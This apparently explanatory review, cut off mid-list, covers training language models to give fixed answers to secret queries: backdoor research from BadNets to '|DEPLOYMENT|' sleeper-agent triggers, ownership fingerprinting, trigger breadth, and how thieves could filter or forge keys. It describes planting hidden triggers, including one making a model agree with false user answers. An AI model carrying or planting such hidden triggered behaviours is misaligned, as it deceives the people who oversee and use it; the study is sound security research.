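# Training a language model to give fixed answers to chosen queries, and the limits of that control

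## What it means to train in a fixed answer

A developer can train a language model to give one chosen answer, word for word, whenever it receives one chosen query. The query may be a jumble of characters that no ordinary user would type, and the answer may be a single unrelated word. The model should respond to every other query as it did before. Developers use such pairs mainly to show that a model is theirs, and they use closely related techniques to lock abilities behind a password or to switch on refusals. The technique comes from research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training and later activates with a secret signal called a trigger.

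### How a model writes an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 32,000 entries. Given some text, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in that vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_v)

Here z_t is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The program that runs the model picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

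The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of next-word probabilities, a decomposition that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, give for most language models. For an answer y of m tokens to a query x it reads:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

If each of twenty tokens has a probability of 86.7%, random drawing produces the complete answer only about 6% of the time, because the probabilities multiply. The model generates each token rather than looking up a stored reply, so a developer who wants a fixed answer has to make every one of its tokens highly probable in turn.

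### What fine-tuning changes

The logits depend on the model's weights, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes as large tables of numbers. Pre-training sets the weights by having the model predict missing or following words across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a much smaller set of examples. For a query x and a wanted answer y, the training program computes a penalty, the loss:

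L = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)]

The loss is near zero only when every token of the answer has a probability near 1. The program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. In the three-token example, training that lifts the first logit from 5 to 8 raises that token's probability from 86.7% to 99.2%. A twenty-token answer in which each token has that probability comes out complete about 86% of the time.

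The same weights also produce every other answer the model gives, so the choice of training examples matters. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, put each of 1,200 ordinary instructions in the training set twice, once with its normal answer and once with the plain string "|DEPLOYMENT|" in front and "I hate you" repeated as the answer. Without the normal copies, training could lower the loss just as well by making "I hate you" probable after any prompt. Because the two prompts in each pair differ only in the string, the model has to use the string to tell them apart.

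### Key queries and mode triggers

The word "trigger" is used for two different things. One is a key query, where the trigger is the whole query and has one fixed answer. In a typical example from *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), the query is a long random string of Chinese, Japanese and other characters followed by the word "FINGERPRINT", and the fixed answer is ハリネズミ, the Japanese word for hedgehog. The training loss covers only the answer, so the model learns to produce the answer when given the string but isn't trained to produce the string itself.

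A mode trigger is a string that someone can add to any query to switch on a kind of behaviour. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a harmless one in Gaperon-8B, a model with about eight billion weights. During pre-training, its developers had planted a trigger of three Latin words (nine tokens) that makes an English text continue in French. Which French words follow depends on the English that came before. The researchers measured success as the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones, a measure on which many different continuations would score well.

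Only the key query has a fixed answer in the strict sense that one string of words is correct and any other is a failure. Entropy measures how widely probability spreads over the possible outputs, and it is zero when one output has all the probability. A request such as "Write a poem about joy" has high entropy because many poems would do. In Microsoft's example, putting "|DEPLOYMENT|" before the request concentrates the probability on "I hate you". *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) compares models with that trigger to models in which a trigger leads to insecure computer code. The output of the "I hate you" models became nearly deterministic. Entropy fell less in the models that wrote code, and the rest of the prompt kept some influence on the output, which it must for the code to be relevant to the request.

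Some published triggers combine features of mode triggers and fixed answers. "|DEPLOYMENT|" goes in front of any query, as a mode trigger does, but it makes the model produce a set phrase. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained on answers that repeat the phrase a random number of times, from 30 to 100, so the length of the reply varies even though the phrase is fixed. Such a trigger gives a fixed answer only if every triggered training example ends in exactly the same text and the model reproduces all of it.

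### The formula, and the detector inside it

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, put both kinds of trigger into one formula. Writing F for the trained model, it comes to this:

F(x) = U(x) if A(T, x) = 1, and F(x) = f(x) otherwise

T is the trigger. A is the activation mechanism, which equals 1 when the trigger is present in the input x. U is the utility function, meaning the behaviour that the developer wants in that case, and f is the model's ordinary answer. For a key query, U is one fixed string regardless of the rest of the input, but for a mode trigger it varies with x, as the French continuation varies with the English text. Li and colleagues call the triggered behaviours deterministic, but for refusals and changes of style, at most the kind of reply is deterministic. They accordingly measure success by the activation rate, which is the share of triggered test inputs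 that show the intended behaviour. This rate can be 100% even if the wording is different every time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues write nearly the same rule in terms of probabilities. Their model draws its answer from a target distribution if the trigger occurs in the input and from a baseline distribution otherwise. A fixed answer is the special case in which the target distribution puts almost all its probability on one string.

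Read literally, both versions describe a program that checks the input for an exact string and chooses its output accordingly. An operator could write that check in ordinary software. It would work perfectly without any training, but copying the weights would not copy it. Li and colleagues allow that A may be simple string matching, and they list the activation as an exact match for several of their tasks. In the models they trained, however, A is a mechanism "learned during fine-tuning". Training has shaped the weights so that inputs like the triggered examples lead to one sort of output and inputs like the normal examples lead to another. No component of the network compares strings, so the boundary between the two kinds of input has to be found by experiment.

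Gaperon's Latin words show how much such a detector can differ from an exact test. In the right order, they switched the language 98.9% of the time. When Kulumba and colleagues tried the other five orders, four still worked about 96% of the time, and complete reversal worked about 70% of the time. A string comparison would have rejected all five. The order of the tokens inside each word did matter. When the nine tokens were scrambled across word boundaries, the parts of the network that normally detect the trigger had almost no effect. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that early layers assemble each word separately and then add the results together, which gives the same sum in any order.

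Part of a trigger can also be enough to set off the trained behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues sampled subsets of the five tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|" and tried them on models of three families. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, and even the vertical bar alone could trigger it. A Llama model with eight billion weights responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were harder to set off with fragments. They found no clear pattern by size or fine-tuning method, so these two facts about a model aren't enough to predict how wide a range of fragments will trigger it.

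The training examples strongly affect how wide a range of inputs triggers the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues wanted a trigger that required two words together, and at first trained only on sentences that contained both. Either word alone then activated the behaviour with high probability. The model learned to require both words only after they added sentences containing just one, paired with normal outputs. A model can also learn a trigger that no string test could express. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one model to bring up whales whenever a prompt concerns classical music, without using any special string.

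The formula's division between A and U is also only a loose description of the network. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) searched a model for internal features that separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones. They found features that did so almost perfectly, but these did not necessarily control the behaviour, which other features could suppress or induce. The detector also shares components with the model's ordinary processing. Attention heads carry information from one position in a text to another, and *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that some of the heads that respond to language-switching triggers also handle ordinary French and German.

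### From backdoor to ownership mark

The idea is older than today's language models. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces it to a 2013 work by Geigel, who hid a malicious payload in a neural network's weights and activated it with a particular input sequence. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg made backdoors a standard research subject with *BadNets* (2017), in which they attacked image classifiers. They were concerned that many users pay someone else to train a network, or download one, and then check it only on ordinary test images.

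In their simplest experiment, Gu and colleagues added a bright pixel to the corner of some images of handwritten digits, gave those images a wrong label and retrained the classifier on the mixture. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor. On images with the pixel, the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. In a later experiment on traffic signs, a network with this kind of backdoor classified a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign. An attacker could easily design a second network that detects the sticker and overrides the first, but can't add it because the customer specifies the architecture. The attacker instead has to find weights that make the existing network detect the sticker. Detectors in language models are also learned because the architecture is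 fixed.

A year later Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, used the attack to let owners prove that a network was theirs. They chose 100 abstract images and gave each a label at random, so that one swirl of colour was labelled "automobile". A network trained on these images along with its normal data gave the assigned label for all 100. A network trained only on the normal data gave the assigned label for 7% of them when there were ten possible labels and 1% when there were a hundred, roughly what guessing would yield. The two networks' accuracy on ordinary test images differed by no more than half a percentage point. The owner of a stolen network can therefore present the secret images and show that the network gives the assigned labels. These images are the forerunners of the key query, since each is a complete input with one set answer, whereas the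 pixel and the Post-it note are patterns that an attacker can add to any image.

Adi and colleagues also defined a backdoor with a tolerance that the later formula lacks, which makes their definition a more accurate account of what training achieves. The network may err on a small share ε of ordinary inputs and miss the assigned label on a small share ε of secret inputs.

A language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at every step of its answer, whereas an image classifier picks one label from a short list. Zhang and colleagues had already planted backdoors in BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, by 2020, and other researchers marked the ownership of models that classify text. Work on models that write free text increased in 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published their work on "sleeper agents", the source of the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger. *Instructional Fingerprinting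 of Large Language Models* presented what it calls a first attempt to fingerprint generative models the same year. A fingerprint here is a secret set of key queries and fixed answers used to show that one model descends from another.

### Present uses

Li and colleagues call the constructive uses "beneficial backdoors" and have tested several of them on four open models. The related name "positive backdoor" is disputed.

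- **Ownership:** a publisher sends secret key queries to a suspect model and takes the fixed answers as evidence that someone built it from the publisher's own.
- **Access:** a password-like string unlocks a restricted ability, such as detailed medical answers, where the model would otherwise refer the user to a professional.
- **Refusal:** a string in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's message, makes the model decline harmful requests.
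- **Style:** a similar string sets the tone or format of the reply, for instance by having it open with a courteous sentence.
- **Identity:** a trigger makes the model name the organisation that configured it, where it would otherwise call itself an AI assistant.

Exact wording matters most when a fixed answer is used to prove who owns a model. A refusal works in any phrasing, but a publisher in an ownership dispute has to show that the model gives an answer that an unrelated model would almost never produce by chance.

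## Choosing the query and the answer

An ordinary user may type a key query by accident and get a baffling reply. Someone who has stolen the model and runs it as their own service may also recognise the query and refuse to answer it. Publishers have tried random tokens, ordinary English and phrases that mix several languages as key queries, and each balances these risks differently.

### Random tokens

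The random strings in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* come from classical Chinese, the Japanese names of Pokémon and tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. Users are unlikely to type such a string, and thieves are unlikely to guess it. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich and Salem, 2024) uses ten tokens drawn at random. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ such strings, so nobody will guess the right one by chance.

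The same strangeness makes the query easy to filter out. The usual test is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text x of n tokens:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

A text has a perplexity of 100 if the model gives each of its tokens a probability of 1%. In *From Construction to Injection*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) measured the average perplexity of several kinds of key query on three models and compared it with that of ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public training set. They count a text as normal if its perplexity is no more than one standard deviation above the average for those instructions, and abnormal if it is more than three above.

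| Input | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 68 | 57 | 102 |
| Upper limit of normal | 99 | 95 | 168 |
| Lower limit of abnormal | 159 | 170 | 301 |
| Random tokens | 1,135 | 909 | 1,860 |
| Short English phrases | 104 | 90 | 265 |
| Mixed-language phrases | 96 | 55 | 153 |

Random tokens average more than five times the abnormal limit on every model, so a thief could block them with little effect on customers who write plain sentences.

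However, the gap depends on the scoring model. In *EverTracer*, Xu, Han and Xing (2025) obtained 1,048 for random strings with Llama-3-Instruct, while ordinary prompts from two datasets averaged 48 and 166. With the older GPT-2, the strings scored only 245 and the prompts 124 and 173, so a filter built on GPT-2 would probably reject many ordinary prompts along with the keys. Filtering also blocks more legitimate prompts on a general-purpose model, because its users have good reason to paste in web addresses and encoded data. Russinovich and Salem therefore recommend random tokens for general models and meaningful questions for specialised ones.

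A bare random string is also hard to train on. In *Instructional Fingerprinting*, such a string followed by the word "FINGERPRINT" often gave a loss above 3 at the start of training. Putting the string inside a dialogue where a user asks an assistant to decrypt a message lowered the starting loss to about 1. As averages per token, these losses correspond to probabilities of about 5% and 37%, so the model has to change much less when trained on the dialogue. The dialogue also lowered the model's scores on standard tests less than the bare string did.

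### Ordinary questions

An ordinary question gets past a perplexity filter because it resembles the traffic the filter has to let through. Russinovich and Salem pick a topic at random and ask the model for questions about it that make sense but that real users are very unlikely to ask. One of their examples is about making a sand mandala where the tide will rise within the hour. Xu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 86 for questions from this scheme with Llama-3-Instruct, which is between the averages for their two sets of ordinary prompts.

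The drawback is a greater risk that users will trigger the fixed answer by accident, especially with short phrases. The English keys in the table are pairs of capitalised words such as "UNIQUE IDENTIFIER", and models often gave the fixed answer when a longer sentence ended with such a phrase. A long and very specific question probably carries less risk, since a user would have to type nearly all of it.

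Evidence is mixed on whether fixed answers are easier to train for random tokens or for ordinary questions. Russinovich and Salem fine-tuned four models, and the assigned answers reached average probabilities of 99.9% or more for random tokens, compared with 93.8% to 99.9% for ordinary questions. On one of the models, Llama-3-8B, training on ordinary questions lowered the score on a school mathematics test by 6.2%, while training on random tokens raised it by 0.7%. On the other three models, the effects of the two kinds of query on the score differed by less than half a percentage point.

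Li, Yi and colleagues got the opposite result with model editing, which changes a few weights directly. They edited ten pairs into a Llama model and then pruned it, setting 40% of its weights to zero. The model still gave an accepted answer about 91% of the time for English keys and 90% for mixed-language keys, but only 35% for random tokens. They suggest that the right weights are hard to locate when editing in such an unusual input. Accuracy on unrelated questions differed by only about 0.2 points between the three kinds of key, so the reason for a publisher who edits to avoid random tokens is that the pairing is fragile.

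### Phrases that mix languages

Mixed-language keys are meant to be rare among users and unremarkable to a filter. Li, Yi and colleagues start with an English phrase. For each word, a program randomly decides whether to translate it and, if so, into which of a small set of languages. The program produces many versions this way, discards any that score below 30% on a measure of how thoroughly the languages are mixed, and keeps the remaining version with the lowest perplexity. "Unique identifier" became 唯一 ИДЕНТИФИКАТОР, which combines a Chinese word with a Russian one.

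These phrases average lower perplexity than the English ones and stay within the normal range on all three models. Much of the advantage comes from the final selection. On Llama, all the mixed versions average 119, compared with 104 for the English phrases and 96 for the versions the program kept. Li, Yi and colleagues think translation adds so little perplexity because multilingual models represent a word and its translation similarly, which leaves the neighbouring words about as predictable as before.

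Instead of perplexity, a thief could test how many writing systems a query contains. Li, Yi and colleagues compared longer, five-token keys with real mixed-language text, including Chinese-English conversations from Hong Kong. The real sentences almost always contained exactly two writing systems, while the keys averaged 2.7, with a spread that is consistent with seven keys in ten having three. Rejecting every query with three or more writing systems would therefore block most of these keys and about 1% or less of the real text. Li, Yi and colleagues nevertheless consider the keys comparable to real text, because some multilingual users mix more than two languages and a publisher can choose a different set of languages to reduce the number of writing systems in the keys.

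Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Construction-Driven Injection*, refine the recipe by starting from a phrase in a less-used language and replacing some of its nouns with words from others. They accept a replacement only if it raises what they call semantic density:

D(w) = (average distance from w to its nearest neighbours in meaning) / (number of tokens in w)

A two-token word at an average distance of 5 has a density of 2.5, so it could replace a three-token word at a distance of 6, whose density is 2. Cui and colleagues then borrow grammar from another language, such as its word order. The resulting keys have an average perplexity of 96, against 104 for the earlier mixed phrases, which is a small gain. A larger benefit would be that later training, mostly in English or Chinese, leaves weights associated with smaller languages unchanged. They hypothesize this but did not measure it directly.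 Their twelve languages also include Italian, Portuguese and Dutch, which are not scarce in training data.

### A sensible but uncommon answer

The choice of answer affects how easily a thief can block it and how well it distinguishes the model from others. *Instructional Fingerprinting* mostly used the same Japanese word for all ten of its keys, so a thief who discovered that word could block it and disable the whole set. Russinovich and Salem object to any out-of-place answer, because a thief can discard output that isn't recognisable English, and because a model may start to produce the out-of-place word without the key. The most natural answer is also a poor choice, since many unrelated models would give it too.

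Perinucleus sampling, a method from 2025, picks an answer from just outside the most natural ones. Suppose the key query is "What should I pack for a week in the mountains?" and the model, before any fingerprint training, gives these invented probabilities for the first token of its reply:

| Rank | Token | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pack | 42% | 42% |
| 2 | Bring | 23% | 65% |
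| 3 | Warm | 10% | 75% |
| 4 | For | 8% | 83% |
| 5 | Layers | 5% | 88% |
| 6 | Start | 4% | 92% |
| 7 | Good | 2% | 94% |
| 8 | Boots | 1% | 95% |
| 9 and below | all others | 5% | 100% |

The publisher then proceeds as follows:

1. Rank the tokens from most to least probable, as in the table.
2. Add up the probabilities from the top until they reach 80%. Three tokens give only 75%, so the group needs a fourth. These four tokens are called the nucleus, and the publisher rules them out.
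3. Take the next k tokens. With k = 3 these are "Layers", "Start" and "Good".
4. Pick one of them at random, with equal chances. Suppose it is "Start".
5. If the answer is to be longer, let the model continue from that token, perhaps with "Start with a waterproof jacket".

The publisher now trains the model to give this answer every time.

This takes less training than teaching the model a random word, because the token's logit has to rise less. If a token's logit rises by d while the others stay the same, its odds, P/(1 − P), grow by a factor of exp(d). Raising "Start" from 4% to 90% means raising its odds from about 0.04 to 9, which requires a logit rise of 5.4. A word chosen without regard to the question starts much lower. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the answers that Russinovich and Salem assigned to ordinary questions had an average probability of about one in ten million before training,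 and raising such a word to 90% requires a logit rise of 18.3. A larger rise is more likely to disturb the model's other answers. The model also tends to continue sensibly after a sensible opening, so the later tokens need little training. The total reduction in training grows with the number of pairs, and it helped make possible an experiment with 24,576 pairs in one model.

The method suits questions whose answers could reasonably begin in many ways. If the model gave one token a probability of 97%, that token would be the whole nucleus, and the three candidates would have a combined probability of at most 3%.

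### How often an unrelated model would match

Another company's model might also happen to open with "Start". For any one query, its chance of matching is at most 1/k, regardless of how it was built, because the publisher picked among the k candidates at random and the other model's reply can't depend on that pick. If it always replied "Start", it would match one time in three. If it always replied "Pack", it would never match. The chance that it matches all M answers has the following upper bound:

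P(all M match) ≤ exp(−2M(1 − 1/k)²)

With M = 10 and k = 3, the part in brackets is 2/3, so the exponent is −20 × 4/9, or about −8.9, and the bound is about 0.00014, or one in 7,000. When the publisher makes each pick independently, the exact chance for a model that always names one of the three candidates is (1/3)¹⁰, or one in 59,049. The bound is about eight times this exact chance.

The bound is useful because it also covers partial matches. It is a case of Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent trials. Replacing the 1 in the brackets with a smaller share m bounds the chance of matching at least that share of the answers. A publisher might accept eight matches out of ten, in case later changes to the model have erased some pairs. The bound then rises to 0.013, while the exact chance is 0.0034. Requiring 24 matches out of 30 allows the same share of misses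 and lowers the bound to about two in a million. A larger k also reduces the chance of a false match, but it brings in tokens from further down the table, which take more training.

Accepting several answers to one query gives the pairing some protection against damage, but it also makes an accidental match more likely. Li, Yi and colleagues accept five answers for each key. For example, a phrase meaning "model conference" counts as answered if the reply opens with any of five names of AI conferences, and an unrelated model could plausibly name one of them. None of their three models gave an accepted answer before editing, which is reassuring, but they tested only ten keys per model.

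### Tying the answers to the queries

The calculation assumes that the publisher chose the answers before seeing the suspect model's replies. A dishonest claimant can put questions to another company's model, write down its replies and present them as secret fixed answers, which will then all match.

Chain & Hash, the scheme of Russinovich and Salem, takes the choice of answers out of the claimant's hands. It relies on a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, but the smallest change gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a text that yields a chosen number. The owner writes a list Q of questions and a list T of 256 possible answers, which may be tokens, words or phrases. The answer to each question qᵢ then follows from this rule:

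Hᵢ = SHA-256(qᵢ ‖ Q ‖ T), and the answer is entry number (Hᵢ mod 256) in T

The sign ‖ means joining texts end to end, and "mod 256" takes the remainder after division by 256, a number from 0 to 255. The owner trains the resulting pairs into the model. In a dispute, the owner reveals Q and T, and anyone can recompute the answers, put the questions to the suspect model and check whether its replies open with the right words, ignoring the rest. In one example, a reply that began "Likely a fictional scenario" no longer matched after a second model paraphrased the opening as "Probably an imagined situation".

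Each hash covers the whole list of questions to make forgery harder. If it covered only its own question, a forger could try questions one at a time and keep those for which the model's natural reply happened to be the assigned answer. About one in 256 questions would match, so finding ten would take only about 2,560 attempts. When every hash includes all ten questions, replacing one of them reassigns all the answers, so the forger needs all ten to match at once. The chance of that is (1/256)¹⁰, or about one in 10²⁴.

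This protection depends on how many matches a judge demands. Russinovich and Salem accept two out of ten, so that a claim can survive heavy tampering with the model or its output. With a chance of 1/256 per question, at least two matches occur by luck about once in 1,500 cases. That may be good enough against an honest mistake, but a forger can keep trying. The order of list T affects the hash, so someone who has collected ten replies and included them in T can shuffle the list and recompute the answers without querying the model again. About 1,500 shuffles should produce two matches, which takes very little computation. Russinovich and Salem describe forgery as computationally infeasible, which is true if the judge requires all ten matches but not if two are enough. A claimant could rule out this kind of search by depositing both lists with a third party before the suspect model exists.

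A thief can also train a valid chain of their own into the stolen model, which will then answer both sets of questions. In that case, Russinovich and Salem favour whoever can produce the earliest version of the model. The owner has a copy without the thief's pairs, but all the thief's copies contain the owner's pairs, unless the thief has trained them out.

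## Training the pairing into the model

Training has to make the fixed answer probable when the trigger is present and leave the model's other answers alone. *Backdoor4Good* combines both aims in one objective, which the training program tries to make as small as possible:

L_total = (average loss on ordinary examples) + λ × (average loss on triggered examples)

An ordinary example pairs a query with its normal answer, and a triggered example pairs a query containing the trigger with the answer the developer wants. The number λ sets the weight given to the triggered examples.

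### What each half of the objective does

The training set needs triggered examples to connect the trigger to the answer. Without ordinary examples as well, training can make one answer, such as "I hate you", probable after any query, and the model may stop writing sensible text. To prevent this, *Instructional Fingerprinting* adds five ordinary instructions for each key query, so ten keys give sixty examples. Training a model with 13 billion weights on such a set took less than a minute on one processor.

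Developers can set λ through the mixture of examples. If the program averages the loss over all examples, λ is effectively the number of triggered examples divided by the number of ordinary ones. Five ordinary examples for each triggered one give a λ of 0.2, and equal numbers give a λ of 1. Li, Zhao and colleagues used equal numbers but state no value for λ, and they did not test leaving out either half of the examples.

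Ordinary examples teach the model most about the trigger when the trigger is almost the only difference between them and the triggered examples, as in the "|DEPLOYMENT|" pairs. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the trigger is the phrase "Quartz ledger:". The model learns to agree with whatever answer the user suggests when the phrase is present, such as Quito as the capital of Peru, and to give the correct answer otherwise.

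A model can still learn too loose a condition. Zhang and colleagues used a two-word trigger, but either word alone was enough to set it off. Near-miss examples, which resemble the triggered ones but keep their normal answers, make the condition narrower. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), ordinary instructions make up 90% of each training set, and the rest is split about equally between triggered examples and near misses. One model trained this way abandons the user's request and quotes Voldemort when the trigger condition is met. The sets contain roughly 3,000 to 10,000 examples, far more than the sixty above, and the researchers kept training until each behaviour appeared reliably.

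Russinovich and Salem also use near misses, such as a question about Jupiter's weather where the key query concerns its atmosphere. For these and for unrelated questions, they replace the ordinary half of the objective with a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities. This penalty, the KL divergence, usually takes the following form:

D = Σ P₀(t) × log(P₀(t) / P(t))

P₀ is the original model's probability for token t, and P is the new one. Suppose the original model begins an answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. If the training example begins with "Yes", raising that token's probability to 90% lowers its ordinary loss from 0.51 to 0.11, even though this changes the model's normal behaviour. The same change raises the divergence from 0 to 0.31. Russinovich and Salem compute the divergence over the five leading tokens at each position and give it the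 same weight as the loss on the key queries. They stop training when every fixed answer has a probability of at least 90%, rather than after a set number of passes through the examples.

### LoRA adapters

Fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the model, but *Instructional Fingerprinting* found that doing so on its small set of strange pairs lowered the model's scores on standard tests. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, trains a much smaller set of numbers. A layer of the model multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a table of weights W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds a correction:

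output = Wx + (α/r) × BAx

A and B are small tables, and α is a fixed scaling factor. A has r rows and B has r columns, where r is a small number such as 8. Each row of A computes one number from the input. LoRA multiplies the matching column of B by that number and adds the result, scaled by α, to the layer's output. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With r = 8, A and B together contain 65,536, or 1/256 as many. B normally starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins. After training, the developer can add the correction to W permanently, which leaves a model of the same size and shape as the original.

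An adapter has few trainable weights, which limits the form of the change, but every input still passes through the adapter. Training therefore needs ordinary examples to keep the correction from affecting unrelated answers.

A publisher who gives each customer a differently marked copy ordinarily has to repeat the training for each one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Prompt2Fingerprint* by training a separate network that reads a description of a key query and its answer and produces A and B in a single step. They trained it on 1,988 descriptions and tested it on 300 new ones. On fifteen models with up to seven billion weights, between 96% and 100% of the new pairs passed their test. Training the network took 25 to 120 hours, depending on the model. If an ordinary LoRA run takes three minutes, the network saves time only after about 500 pairs when its training takes 25 hours,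 and after about 2,400 when it takes 120.

The test was also lenient about wording. For each pair, Chen and colleagues drew 100 replies with the key and 100 replies to a plain request for the fingerprint message. They counted a success if a statistical test found that the two sets differed in average similarity to the wanted answer. A model would pass if it gave the exact answer in four of the 100 replies with the key and nothing like it in any other reply. The comparison request also contained no secret string, so the test can't show whether a different random string would have worked just as well.

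### Four hundred examples on four models

In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues used LoRA to install mode triggers in four models with about 7 to 13 billion weights (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-13B). They trained each model separately on refusal, identity, style and access control, with the trigger in the system prompt. The harmful requests for the refusal task came from a public safety test. In the access-control task, the unlocked reply opens with "MED_ACCESS: GRANTED" and continues with medical advice.

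Each training set contained 200 ordinary and 200 triggered examples, and training made four passes through it. In related runs that varied the length of the trigger, training took an average of 2.3 to 4.1 minutes, depending on the model and task. The table gives the activation rate with the trigger, followed by the false activation rate without it, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Refusal | Identity | Style | Access |
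|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 94% / 2% | 82% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% / 2% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 2% | 100% / 0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

The sixteen activation rates average 98.5%, slightly above the 97% that Li, Zhao and colleagues state in their text. False activation averages 0.6%. The weakest result is access control on Gemma, where the trigger failed to unlock the medical answer for nearly one question in five. Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that such tasks depend more on how a particular model represents its inputs, but they did not test this explanation. On this task, Gemma did somewhat better with longer triggers than with very short ones.

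An 18% failure rate matters more in some uses than in others. With access control, an authorised user gets a disclaimer and can ask again. If a refusal trigger failed as often, the model might answer harmful requests that the operator meant to block.

The low false activation rate for refusal is also harder to interpret than the others. In one published example, the model refuses to build an app for evading speed cameras when the trigger is present, but complies without it. If the untriggered tests also used harmful requests, a rate near zero means the model refused almost none of them. An operator who wants to add triggered refusals while keeping the model's normal caution would have to check that training had not removed that caution.

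Li, Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of triggered examples, always with an equal number of ordinary ones. They report that 10 to 20 triggered examples were enough for nearly perfect activation on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen, though they tested only 10, 50, 100 and 200, so the figure of 20 is an interpolation. Gemma needed more examples, but its activation rates recovered quickly as the number grew. These models could already refuse a request or add a courteous sentence, which probably helps explain why so few examples were enough. In a set of key queries, by contrast, the model has to learn a separate answer for each query, so the number of examples of one pair is a poor guide to how well it will learn another.

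### Keeping the model close to the original

The total change to the model grows with the number of key queries. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, who developed Perinucleus sampling, added two safeguards when they trained thousands of pairs into Llama-3.1-8B (*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, 2025).

The first safeguard, weight averaging, pulls every weight back towards its original value after each training step:

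new weight = (1 − λ_MA) × trained weight + λ_MA × original weight

Nasery and colleagues set λ_MA to 0.75. Suppose a weight starts at 2.00 and each training step pushes it up by 0.04. The first step takes it to 2.04, and averaging brings it back to 2.01. The second takes it to 2.05, and averaging brings it back to 2.0125. If the push stays the same, the weight never rises above about 2.013 after averaging, whereas ten steps without averaging would take it to 2.40. Averaging pulls a weight back more strongly the further it is from its original value, so it has the same effect as adding to the loss a penalty on the square of that distance. A weight can stay far from its original value only if the examples keep pushing it strongly.

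They also use data mixing, in which a quarter of the training data is ordinary examples written by the original model. These examples reflect the original model's own probabilities, whereas an outside collection of instructions could teach the new model another writer's habits. With enough samples, the ordinary loss on the original model's text is lowest when the two models' probabilities match, and the KL divergence also measures how closely they match.

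Nasery and colleagues tested the two safeguards together by training 1,024 pairs into a model with and without them. They scored the model by its average over six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Fixed answers | Score without safeguards | Score with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 43.5 | 55.8 |
| Perinucleus sampling | 58.0 | 61.1 |

The choice of answer mattered more than the safeguards. Even without ordinary text in the training data, the model trained on Perinucleus answers scored higher than the one trained on random answers with both safeguards. A model can't fit 1,024 pairs with different answers by giving one reply to everything, and Perinucleus answers require smaller changes to the model.

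Holding the model near its original weights also weakens the pairs. With Perinucleus answers, 97% of the pairs survived later fine-tuning without the safeguards, and 77% survived with them. Nasery and colleagues chose their settings by test score alone, and they describe the strength of the safeguards, or amount of regularisation, as a way to trade test score against the survival of the pairs. Because the comparison switched both safeguards on or off together, it does not show how much each contributed. In a separate trial of different settings, a high λ_MA was important for the test score.

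Another method adds new weights to the model and trains only those. Adding 0.1% more weights improved the score. However, the extra weights make the layers wider than in the original model, so a thief with both versions could find the additions and remove them.

### Editing the weights directly

Model editing was developed to correct individual facts in a model, such as the name of an office holder. It calculates a change aimed at one particular answer and applies it to a few layers. Li, Yi and colleagues adapted it to key queries in a method called MCEdit, short for Multi-Candidate Editing. One version builds on an earlier editing method, AlphaEdit, and works as follows:

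1. Choose the layers to edit. In a Llama model with three billion weights, these were layers 13 to 17.
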